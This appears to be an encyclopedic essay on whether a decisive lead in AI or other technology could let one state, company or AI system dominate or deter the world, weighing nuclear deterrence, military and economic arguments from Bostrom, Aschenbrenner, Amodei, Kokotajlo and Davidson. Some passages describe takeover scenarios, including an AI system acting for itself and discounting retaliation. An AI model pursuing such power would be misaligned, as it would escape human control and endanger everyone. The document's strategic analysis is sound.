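# Whether a decisive technological lead would let one actor dominate or deter the rest of the world

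## What counts as a decisive lead, and what it must overcome

A technological lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current level. Small leads are common in war and industry, and they rarely decide the outcome. A very large lead might let one actor dominate the rest of the world, or at least deter it. Strategists first asked whether it would when the United States had the atomic bomb and no other country did, a monopoly that lasted four years. Philosophers, AI researchers and government advisers now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. Some of them expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make rapid progress by improving their own successors, and think it could put whoever starts it far ahead of everyone else.

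Suppose one state is five years ahead of its nearest rival in every technology that matters to war. It can build aircraft that the rival cannot shoot down and read messages that the rival believes are secret. That lead might be enough to make the rival withdraw from a disputed island, but not enough to make it close its laboratories, admit foreign inspectors, or pay foreign taxes. Much of the disagreement over "decisive" leads comes from people who have different demands in mind.

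### Domination and the singleton

A decisive lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The words "and other" matter because money, allies and surprise can make up for a small technological lead. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the state of the rest of the world. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

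People who want the United States to race for advanced AI tend to use looser terms. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, but they fall short of it. A state can have robust military superiority over a nuclear-armed neighbour and still be unable to make it obey.

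Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already described the singleton, a world order that an actor might use a decisive strategic advantage to create. In a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nothing could thwart, or even a moral code that enough people adopted and enforced on one another. Conquest is only one route to a singleton, but Bostrom thinks a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could produce one, because the leader would use its superiority to keep others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depends. He adds that with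 good enough surveillance, the arrangement might be permanent.

It is hard to tell whether any particular weapon would meet such a high standard. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test. An actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while it continues to develop its own. An actor that keeps advancing while its rivals stand still will eventually dominate them, whether or not it ever tries to govern them. Requiring political will departs from Bostrom, who treated having an advantage as separate from being willing to use it. Pimpale's example is a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares an immune few. A terrorist group might accept that result and a democracy would not, so the same weapon could give the terrorist group a decisive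 advantage but not the democracy.

This makes the test easier to apply but less reliable, because governments change, and an option that no elected leader would consider in peacetime can look different to one who is losing a war. The test is also more demanding than it looks. Pimpale notes that an enforceable treaty could meet it without any fighting. Without a treaty, the leading state would have to order great powers to stop their research, which is about as large a demand as one state can make of another.

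Mateusz also separates two claims. The first is that some possible AI technology would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that the United States could get that technology from where it now stands, soon enough to justify the investment. Such technology could be possible in principle but still decades away.

### Destroying, deterring, compelling and governing

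"Domination" covers several powers, and an actor may have some without the others. The power to destroy is physical. To deter is to prevent an action by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. To compel is to use a threat to make somebody do something or give something up. To govern, as Bostrom's singleton does, is to set taxes and borders and be obeyed year after year.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes using force to take what you want from using threats to make someone give it to you. Force works on weeds and floods as well as armies, but pain works only on a victim with something to lose. Inflicting pain gains nothing directly; it is useful because the victim wants to avoid more of it. Violence therefore coerces only if the victim expects it and can avoid it by giving in. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners,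 soldiers tend to dislike this account because it makes success depend on the enemy's cooperation, even if that cooperation is reluctant.

War Room's *How Much for the Pen?*, a discussion of Schelling from the US Army War College, divides coercion into deterring and compelling. Compelling is generally harder, because a state that gives in has to change what it is doing, often in public, and may expect another demand soon after. A state that heeds a deterrent threat can carry on as before and claim that it never meant to act.

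An actor can have the power to destroy and none of the others. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, observes that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with no more than ordinary human intelligence. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a lecture on nuclear war, describes a case in which people had very nearly this power alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles and gave themselves independent authority to launch them. Their superiors discovered this only after the crisis. In the meantime, the officers could have started a nuclear war, but they could not deter anyone, because Moscow did not know about the arrangement and they had made no demand that anyone could meet. The US government could use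 the same missiles to deter, because Soviet leaders knew about them, thought Washington might fire them, and could avoid that by holding back.

A technological leader whose advantage depends on secrecy cannot easily use it to deter or compel rivals. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals would neutralise if they knew of them. An actor can win just by threatening to use a public capability but has to use a covert one to achieve anything with it, which is why Pimpale expects covert capabilities to do more harm.

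In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) says an AI system has a "major strategic advantage" once it is capable enough to threaten society with catastrophe, whether or not it could go on to rule. Mateusz infers that an AI system might be able to wreck or badly destabilise civilisation and still be no use for reliably reordering the world in one country's favour.

Of the aims a decisive lead might serve, governing a country differs most from destroying it. American forces and their allies drove the Taliban from Kabul and Saddam Hussein from Baghdad within weeks, but the United States could not then settle how either country would be run. Mateusz calls both wars, along with Vietnam, abject failures by a far stronger side to change a regime or secure victory for its preferred faction. This overlooks the early victories in Afghanistan and Iraq, which support the distinction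 between destroying and governing better than plain defeats would. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have met attempts at contact with violence despite having only stone-age tools. This case is weaker evidence because, as Mateusz concedes, outsiders have little to gain there.

### Why a nuclear-armed rival is the hardest obstacle

Against an enemy without nuclear weapons, an actor with a technological lead can do what states did in earlier wars: defeat the army, then threaten the defenceless country behind it. Slantchev explains how nuclear weapons changed this. In earlier wars, a state that destroyed its enemy's forces also removed most of the enemy's means of hurting it. With nuclear weapons, each side can devastate the other without first winning a battle, and a country that cannot protect itself can still hit back.

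A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the attacked side's retaliation. Slantchev uses "first-strike capability" only for the ability to launch an opening attack that would eliminate the enemy's power to retaliate. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

Strikes also differ by target. A countervalue strike targets what a country values, such as its cities, industry and food supply. A counterforce strike targets the enemy's weapons and command system to prevent retaliation; one aimed only at the leadership is called a decapitation strike. Payne (2023) describes the choice between targeting cities and targeting forces as the fundamental divide in the American public debate over how large an arsenal deterrence needs, and notes that counterforce targets are typically more numerous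 and harder to threaten.

A would-be world ruler needs counterforce, the ability to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they can be used. This is harder than retaliating against cities. Slantchev estimates that it takes two warheads to destroy a hardened missile silo and one to obliterate a city, and the victim can also hide its weapons or keep them moving. In the Cold War the United States spread its forces over bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, and each part of this triad was supposed to be able to destroy the Soviet Union without the other two. Planners sized the stockpile by how many weapons would survive a first strike, though critics mocked stockpiles that could destroy the world several times over. A state that expects to lose 80% of its weapons before it can reply needs five times as many as it means to fire. Even a first strike that destroyed 99% of a 1,000-warhead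 arsenal would leave ten warheads.

Shooting down those ten is also hard. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. For 20 to 25 minutes of that, its warheads coast through space among decoys that the defender cannot tell from real warheads. The defender can pick out the warheads once they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then less than a minute remains before impact. Slantchev concludes that defending cities is impossible, though he was judging the technology of 2014, not what an actor with far more advanced technology might build.

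When two states both have second-strike capability, neither can gain by attacking the other, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. The two states need not be equals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose one major American city in the process. A nuclear-armed rival is therefore much harder to dominate than any other, because the leader may be ahead in every part of the contest and still face losses it will not accept. A longer lead does not reduce those losses unless it lets the leader stop the last few warheads.

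In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that a threat can deter even if carrying it out would badly hurt the one who made it, as long as the other side believes it. He calls this a paradox of deterrence. A rival about to lose its independence is easier to believe than a government that promises to accept destruction for a distant ally.

Pimpale lists the ways mutual assured destruction can fail: the rival's leaders may be dead or unwilling to order retaliation, their weapons may not survive the attack, or the retaliation may not hurt the attacker enough, because it has shelters or missile defences or does not care about its own losses. A new technology that causes none of these failures leaves the leading state as exposed to retaliation as before, so Katzke and Futerman count a military advantage as decisive only if it can defeat nuclear retaliation. Small arsenals may be easier to overcome.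 Slantchev judged in 2014 that the United States still had a first-strike capability against a country like North Korea. A lead could therefore let one actor control most of the world's states, but not the few with larger nuclear arsenals.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classifies AI-enabled "superweapons" by whether they would overcome nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. The paper's examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a country's critical infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A strategic monopoly would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leader's will. That would take something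 like ocean sensors that expose missile submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to remove the enemy's ability to strike back.

Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition, and a rival that saw one coming might try to sabotage the project first. The boundary between the tiers is also less firm than the terms suggest. If a cyberweapon shut down a country's power grid and hospitals, its government would still have its nuclear-armed submarines, and it might use them. The holder of subnuclear dominance can therefore press a nuclear rival only to the point where the rival would rather escalate than give in, and neither side knows exactly where that point lies. Short of it, the leader could force substantial concessions, such as a withdrawal, better trade terms, or perhaps the end of an alliance, but it could not take over the rival's government.

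### A state, a company or an AI system in the lead

States fit the vocabulary of deterrence best because they have arsenals to threaten with and populations that others can threaten. A company that pulled ahead would have data centres and staff but no submarines, and its first obstacle would be its own government, which could regulate it, raid it or take it over. Pimpale therefore expects public capabilities to belong mostly to states. Pimpale's example of a covert capability is a drone swarm that an AI laboratory hides from the state, which is valuable only while it stays secret. How long the actor stays in control also matters. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee with a few hours' access to a superintelligence, or a military junta with a few days' access, could do enough in that time.

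A state that runs the project itself still faces the domestic problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to give a country a decisive advantage abroad would also give the people who control it unprecedented power at home.

The main uncertainty about an AI system that acts on its own account is its motives. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the constraints that keep people from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage do not apply to artificial systems. A machine might not share people's wariness of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. Countervalue threats might also do little to deter a system that ran as many copies in many places and did not care about cities. It would still need electricity and chips, and people or robots to maintain the supply of both. Even if the system were indifferent to retaliation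 and attacked, retaliation could destroy the power stations and factories it needed to rule afterwards.

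## The view that a large lead brings military domination

People who expect an AI lead to bring military domination think of AI more as a workforce than as a weapon. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers would let its owner invent and build weapons much faster than anyone else. A rival that fell far enough behind would then be unable to defend itself, perhaps even with nuclear weapons.

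### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case most boldly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Pimpale credits the essay with much of the idea's current influence on American AI policy.

The argument starts in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier chapter, where Aschenbrenner says that AI only has to learn AI research, not every job, before an intelligence explosion can carry it to superintelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models, though programming is only one part of research.

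In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence then develops weapons, with billions of automated scientists and engineers completing decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to squeezing the twentieth century into less than ten years. An army that began with horses and rifles would have modern tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft soon after that. An enemy advancing at the old pace would still rely on horses. AI would also solve robotics, so robot factories could produce the new weapons in enormous numbers.

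Aschenbrenner's evidence that such a gap would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which held prepared defences and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers. He puts the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Because none of the coalition's equipment was miraculous, he infers that a future leader would not need miraculous technology either. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally large gap.

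He then extends the argument to nuclear powers. Better sensors might find their submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage their missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each one. If the intelligence explosion is fast, even a few months' lead might be enough, because in that time the leader's systems could go from roughly human level to far above it. Those systems might then disable a rival's forces by hacking, before the leader had built any new weapons.

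The Gulf War supports this argument only for conventional armies. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition sought to expel its army from Kuwait, not to govern Iraq. Aschenbrenner also points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. The remaining 1% is about three weapons, which could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

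Aschenbrenner offers no precedent for disarming a nuclear power, only a list of technologies that might one day exist. His argument is helped by the fact that the leader would not need all of them. A good enough missile defence would be enough by itself, and the rival could not know which invention to prepare for. But Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow the leader down. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that there would be "no contest".

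Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to negotiate rather than to conquer. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of AI's peaceful benefits if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. If this deal stopped everyone else from building stronger AI, it would still meet Pimpale's test for a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner also wants the lead because it would allow time for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that it could control its systems, but a two-month lead would be too short for that.

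Lawfare, a website on law and national security, pointed out in a critical reply that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That gives him a stake in the argument, though it doesn't make it wrong.

### What Amodei wants military superiority for

Dario Amodei proposed a similar policy but was less confident about the outcome. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from its adversaries, and gain a lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. The coalition would use that AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick, and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it, as the carrot. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving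 up the competition than fighting a superior enemy. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

This is a plan for compellence that pairs a threat with an inducement. If Beijing preferred the bargain, the coalition would not have to conquer China or be able to survive a nuclear war with it. But a government with a secure nuclear arsenal could refuse the bargain and keep its independence, and Amodei does not explain what the coalition would do then. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it would damage American security regardless of its ethics. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

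By January 2026, Amodei was arguing mainly from the danger that someone else would take the lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. He finds it hard to see how other states could defend themselves if one state's military controlled such a country and nobody else had anything like it, and he compares the contest to a war between humans and mice.

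His answer to the nuclear objection is much more tentative than Aschenbrenner's. AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let an aggressor take control of a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that no single act would justify a nuclear reply. An aggressor could also attack with drones and bet that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons.

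The gradual takeover is the hardest of these to answer, because a second-strike force protects a government only against attacks that it recognises. Amodei grants that all of this may be infeasible and that deterrence may hold, and claims only that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. This is a good reason for democracies to protect their arsenals, as he recommends, but it is not evidence that an actor with a large technological lead could dominate a nuclear power.

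### Kokotajlo's thirty-year rule

Aschenbrenner assumes that a lead of a few years would be enough. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to derive a figure from history in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He was answering people who expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects advancing together and none far ahead. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still become able to take over the world.

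Kokotajlo compared the military strength of states using the Elo scale, which rates chess players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so a 400-point gap means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and about as far above the entire world of 1910. He also claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighters 30 years newer than its opponents would run out of ammunition before it lost. No state conquered the world this way, because several powers advanced together and kept one another in check.

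If a 30-year lead was enough for military domination in the industrial era, then a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that size. The leader could use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, so it could gain such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. It would only have to keep more discoveries secret than any other project did, and prevent leaks. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would get into this position at 30% or more.

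He said he was not a historian, and the 30-year figure is poorly supported. It comes mostly from imagined battles, and a state that won every battle against the armies of 1910 would still have had to supply its troops and garrison the countries it had beaten. The comparisons also leave out large nuclear arsenals. If the United States of 2020 had gone back to 1990, it would have been 30 years ahead of the Soviet Union but still unable to stop thousands of Soviet warheads.

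A few months later Kokotajlo found that he had made a different mistake in his argument by confusing a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Faster progress means that the leader needs less of a lead in time, but it also shortens the lead that a given number of secret ideas provides. Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the leader only about four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace.

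Whether the leader can accumulate secrets fast enough depends on how much of its progress comes from its own research and how much from public discoveries, which every project can use. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each relies on its own engine, the car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. But if a strong wind behind both cars, representing public discoveries, supplies 90% of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

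Kokotajlo, who had first argued nearly the opposite, concluded that when many projects share in the progress, a strong automatic force works against any single leader. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and he guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could keep such a lead. He thought such a company might take over the US government from inside, through lobbying, activism and perhaps underhanded tactics, and did not expect it to fight the government.

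### Why a fast takeoff favours a single leader

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose two projects are three months apart. If takeoff lasts a week, the first project can use a superintelligence for almost three months while the second is still working with human-level systems. If takeoff lasts three years, both projects have powerful systems for most of that time. A faster takeoff is therefore more likely to produce one leader rather than several.

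Pimpale thinks a fast takeoff has become less likely. When Bostrom and others developed the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, many of them pictured AI as a program of explicit logic, like an old chess engine. Such a program could improve itself without long training, and might go from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks. Today's large language models need long training, so Pimpale expects their takeoff to last months or years, with several projects taking off at once.

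Amodei worries that the leader could still gain a "runaway advantage", because if each generation of AI designs the next, whoever has the best system also has the best means of improving it. In January 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which let it do more with the same computing power.

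If they are right, the leader's progress would come mostly from its own research, as Kokotajlo's revised argument requires. Anthropic also observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, which would reduce how much other laboratories gain from their work. Yet Anthropic put American models only "several months" or more ahead in May 2026, despite a far larger supply of advanced chips. It blames the small lead on loopholes in export controls and Chinese copying of American models. Whatever the cause, rivals were still getting a good deal of help from outside their own laboratories.

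### From an invention to a usable force

Even after a very fast takeoff, the leader would have to turn its intelligence into power over other people. Pimpale lists routes that might each be enough: a successful counterforce strike, swarms of autonomous drones, chemical and biological weapons, the capture of industry, the manipulation of people, cyberweapons, nanotechnology, and inventions nobody has imagined yet.

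Pimpale expects the first dangerous inventions to be ones that people already foresee, because those are easiest to reach. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built them. The leader would also have a strong reason to take the first route that worked, since its rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one.

Some of these routes need much less new hardware than others. Cyberattacks and manipulation can use existing computers and networks. Anthropic warns that a government with a new AI model could field better autonomous targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years", and its examples are all software. At today's pace, a sensor network that could track every submarine in an ocean would take years to manufacture and install. So the quickest routes lead mostly to subnuclear dominance, which leaves nuclear deterrence in place.

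More intelligence would not immediately remove the delays in developing new hardware. Pimpale summarises critics who point out that a new weapon may need a great deal of energy and many physical experiments, that armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and that it may fail when first used outside the laboratory. Amodei accepts much of this. Experiments with hardware and materials take time, and many have to happen in sequence. Sometimes the necessary data does not exist. An air force that is short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a country with unlimited intelligence would likewise soon be limited by a shortage of something else.

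Suppose that a submarine-detection system takes ten years to design and another five to build, test and hand over to trained crews. AI that designs 100 times faster than humans would cut the total from fifteen years to just over five, only about a threefold speedup. A rival one year behind in AI would by then have had its own superintelligence for four years and could have used it to look for a countermeasure. The coalition's lead in the Gulf War was in equipment that it had already built and trained with. An attack meant to disarm a nuclear power is especially hard to test because nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy.

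The usual reply is that AI would also speed up the building. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots. In the example above, if AI also cut the five years of building and testing to one, the leader would have its system in a little over a year, and a rival one year behind would hardly have time to respond. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader can build and test its weapons in less time than its lead lasts.

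Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the bottlenecks that slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, from those that slow the automation of the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, disputes the research bottleneck, because smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. About half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. This is a good reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but better algorithms do not by themselves speed up construction. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many physical obstacles eventually, for instance by inventing faster experimental methods, but leaves open how long that would take.

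Automated industry might also benefit the country that builds fastest more than the one with the best AI. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, while permits for American projects can take ten years. He thinks China could outbuild the United States even in the data centres that train AI. If so, an American lead in AI research could shrink by the time factories applied that research.

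### What governments and companies mean by winning

Officials and executives who talk about winning the AI race seldom say what the winner could do. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, as Pimpale quotes it, describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On its face, the phrase refers to leading in the technology and its market. One of the plan's aims is to promote exports of American AI technology, which could give Washington influence over the buyers but not control over them.

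Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and supply chains. He described a strategy of making China independent of foreign suppliers while other countries come to depend on Chinese products. That would give Beijing a powerful means of coercion, but his claim is about trade rather than military power, and it is an American company's account of Beijing's aims.

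Anthropic's stated goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The company says this would help democracies set the rules for AI and get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of about that length would mean "complete dominance". A lead of 12 to 24 months also falls within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but his range applies only once technology in general is advancing at least ten times faster than it did in the industrial era.

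Amodei goes further than his company's paper. He wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and thinks a coalition with the best AI could contain them and limit their abuses. Containment was also American policy towards the Soviet Union, and it left the Soviet government in power. When Amodei writes about world domination, he is describing what a dictatorship, a rogue company or an AI system might do with the same lead. He expects the American advantage in chips to last only a few years, because China is determined to make its own. His company also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories whose chip supply it wants Washington to restrict.

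## The view that a leader could win by economic growth alone

A leader might be able to dominate the world without building any new weapons. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough, it would eventually produce almost everything, and the other countries together would produce too little to challenge it. Tom Davidson makes this case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He considers only the economics, not whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

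The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It says the Trump administration is "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance". But the leads it describes, in investment, performance and adoption, are far smaller than the one Davidson has in mind.

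### How growth could widen a lead

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays the same. Davidson expects AGI to change this because it would let a country turn output into labour. A rich country today can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. Once AI and robots can do the work, it can spend its output on chips and robots, which produce more output to spend on the same things. Growth then speeds up as the economy expands, which Davidson calls superexponential growth. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

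Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, but one started earlier and is now 50% larger. At 3% growth a year, the smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size, so the leader is about 14 years ahead. The lead stays at 14 years as growth accelerates, but the gap in output widens. Once both economies are doubling every two years, the leader is seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large as the follower and gives it over 99% of their combined output.

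Davidson's charts use the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. This makes an economy's growth rate proportional to its size. If the leader initially grows at 3% a year, a follower two-thirds its size grows at 2%. The leader is three times the follower's size after 25 years, six times after 30, and 51 times after 33. Four months later the equation gives the leader infinite output, which no real economy could reach. But the argument depends only on growth becoming very fast for a while, and Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology an economy might double in weeks.

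### How large the leader would have to be

This simple version leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc, and the largest bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

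Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce most of the world's output, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The American share is now a quarter, so multiplying it by eight would give an impossible 200%. In a footnote, Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is now 1 to 3. Eight times that ratio is 8 to 3, so the United States would produce eight-elevenths of the total, or a little over 70%. The same calculation raises China's share from a fifth to two-thirds.

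The calculation shows what a British-sized gain would mean for the United States, but it is weak evidence that one will happen. More than half of those four centuries came before the Industrial Revolution, and a country that starts with 1% of the world's output has much more room to gain on the others than one that starts with 25%.

An alliance could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5% of world output, a majority the bloc would lose if Australia left.

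Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on others for essential goods. For example, it could not quickly build its own versions of the chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon recover. It could also avoid a fall in output by reducing its dependence gradually. But his example assumes that both sides lose the same share of output. If the leader lost its supply of new chips while the others lost only some AI services, its share might fall below half of world output.

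### Why copying is the strongest objection

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technology that the leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to build its R1 model. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when given more computing power to work out an answer.

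Copying shortens the leader's lead in years, which the example of the two economies held constant. Public discoveries had the same effect in Kokotajlo's argument about military technology. A leader might avoid this if it replaced its products every month while human engineers abroad needed a year to understand each one. But its rivals might have AI nearly as good as the leader's, or might buy access to the leader's AI.

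A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to restrain its own companies. When an American company sells advanced AI abroad, it raises American output, but it also helps foreigners grow and learn how the technology works. To outgrow the world, the United States would have to block many sales that would make it richer. Most of the factories and workers that American AI could use are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers, who build robots in German factories, and those robots building more robots in Germany. American companies might keep most of the profit, but the German government could tax the factories or take them over.

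Davidson sees two ways to overcome these obstacles. A small group might seize power in the leading country, run the government and economy with obedient AI, and ban any trade that helped others catch up. Or an American-led alliance might extend today's controls on chip exports and keep AGI from authoritarian countries. He thinks the alliance is more likely, but its members would have to share the technology, so no single country would necessarily dominate.

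Members of an alliance that tries to outgrow the rest of the world might fear each other. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away. He is still unsure whether any country or bloc could pass 90% of world output.

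### Taking resources in space

A country could also grow by claiming resources that nobody yet uses. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that a country able to collect the Sun's entire output could raise its economic output a billionfold, if it did not run out of raw materials first.

Expanding into space would not necessarily increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system, especially if others realised that letting it take more would leave them defenceless. It could get a larger share if the first to arrive could keep the rest out, but Davidson leaves open whether that would be possible.

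Space matters to Davidson's argument mainly as a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology. Once it runs out of things to invent, others will catch up and its share will fall. If it takes 90% of the solar system's resources before then, the others can match its technology but not its supply of energy and materials. Taking those resources seems to conflict with Davidson's claim that the leader would break no international norms, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space.

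### Whether one company could do it

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that helped its rivals, because it has one management, but it would start with far less capital. Davidson supposes that a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company has nine months before a rival catches up, doubling its capital every month would bring it to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. But Davidson expected capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion.

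He later decided that he should have made the calculation for the more capable AI that would exist after an intelligence explosion, and now thinks the company's chances are better. He still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because the company's own government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### The RAND model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the conditions under which copying closes a lead. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

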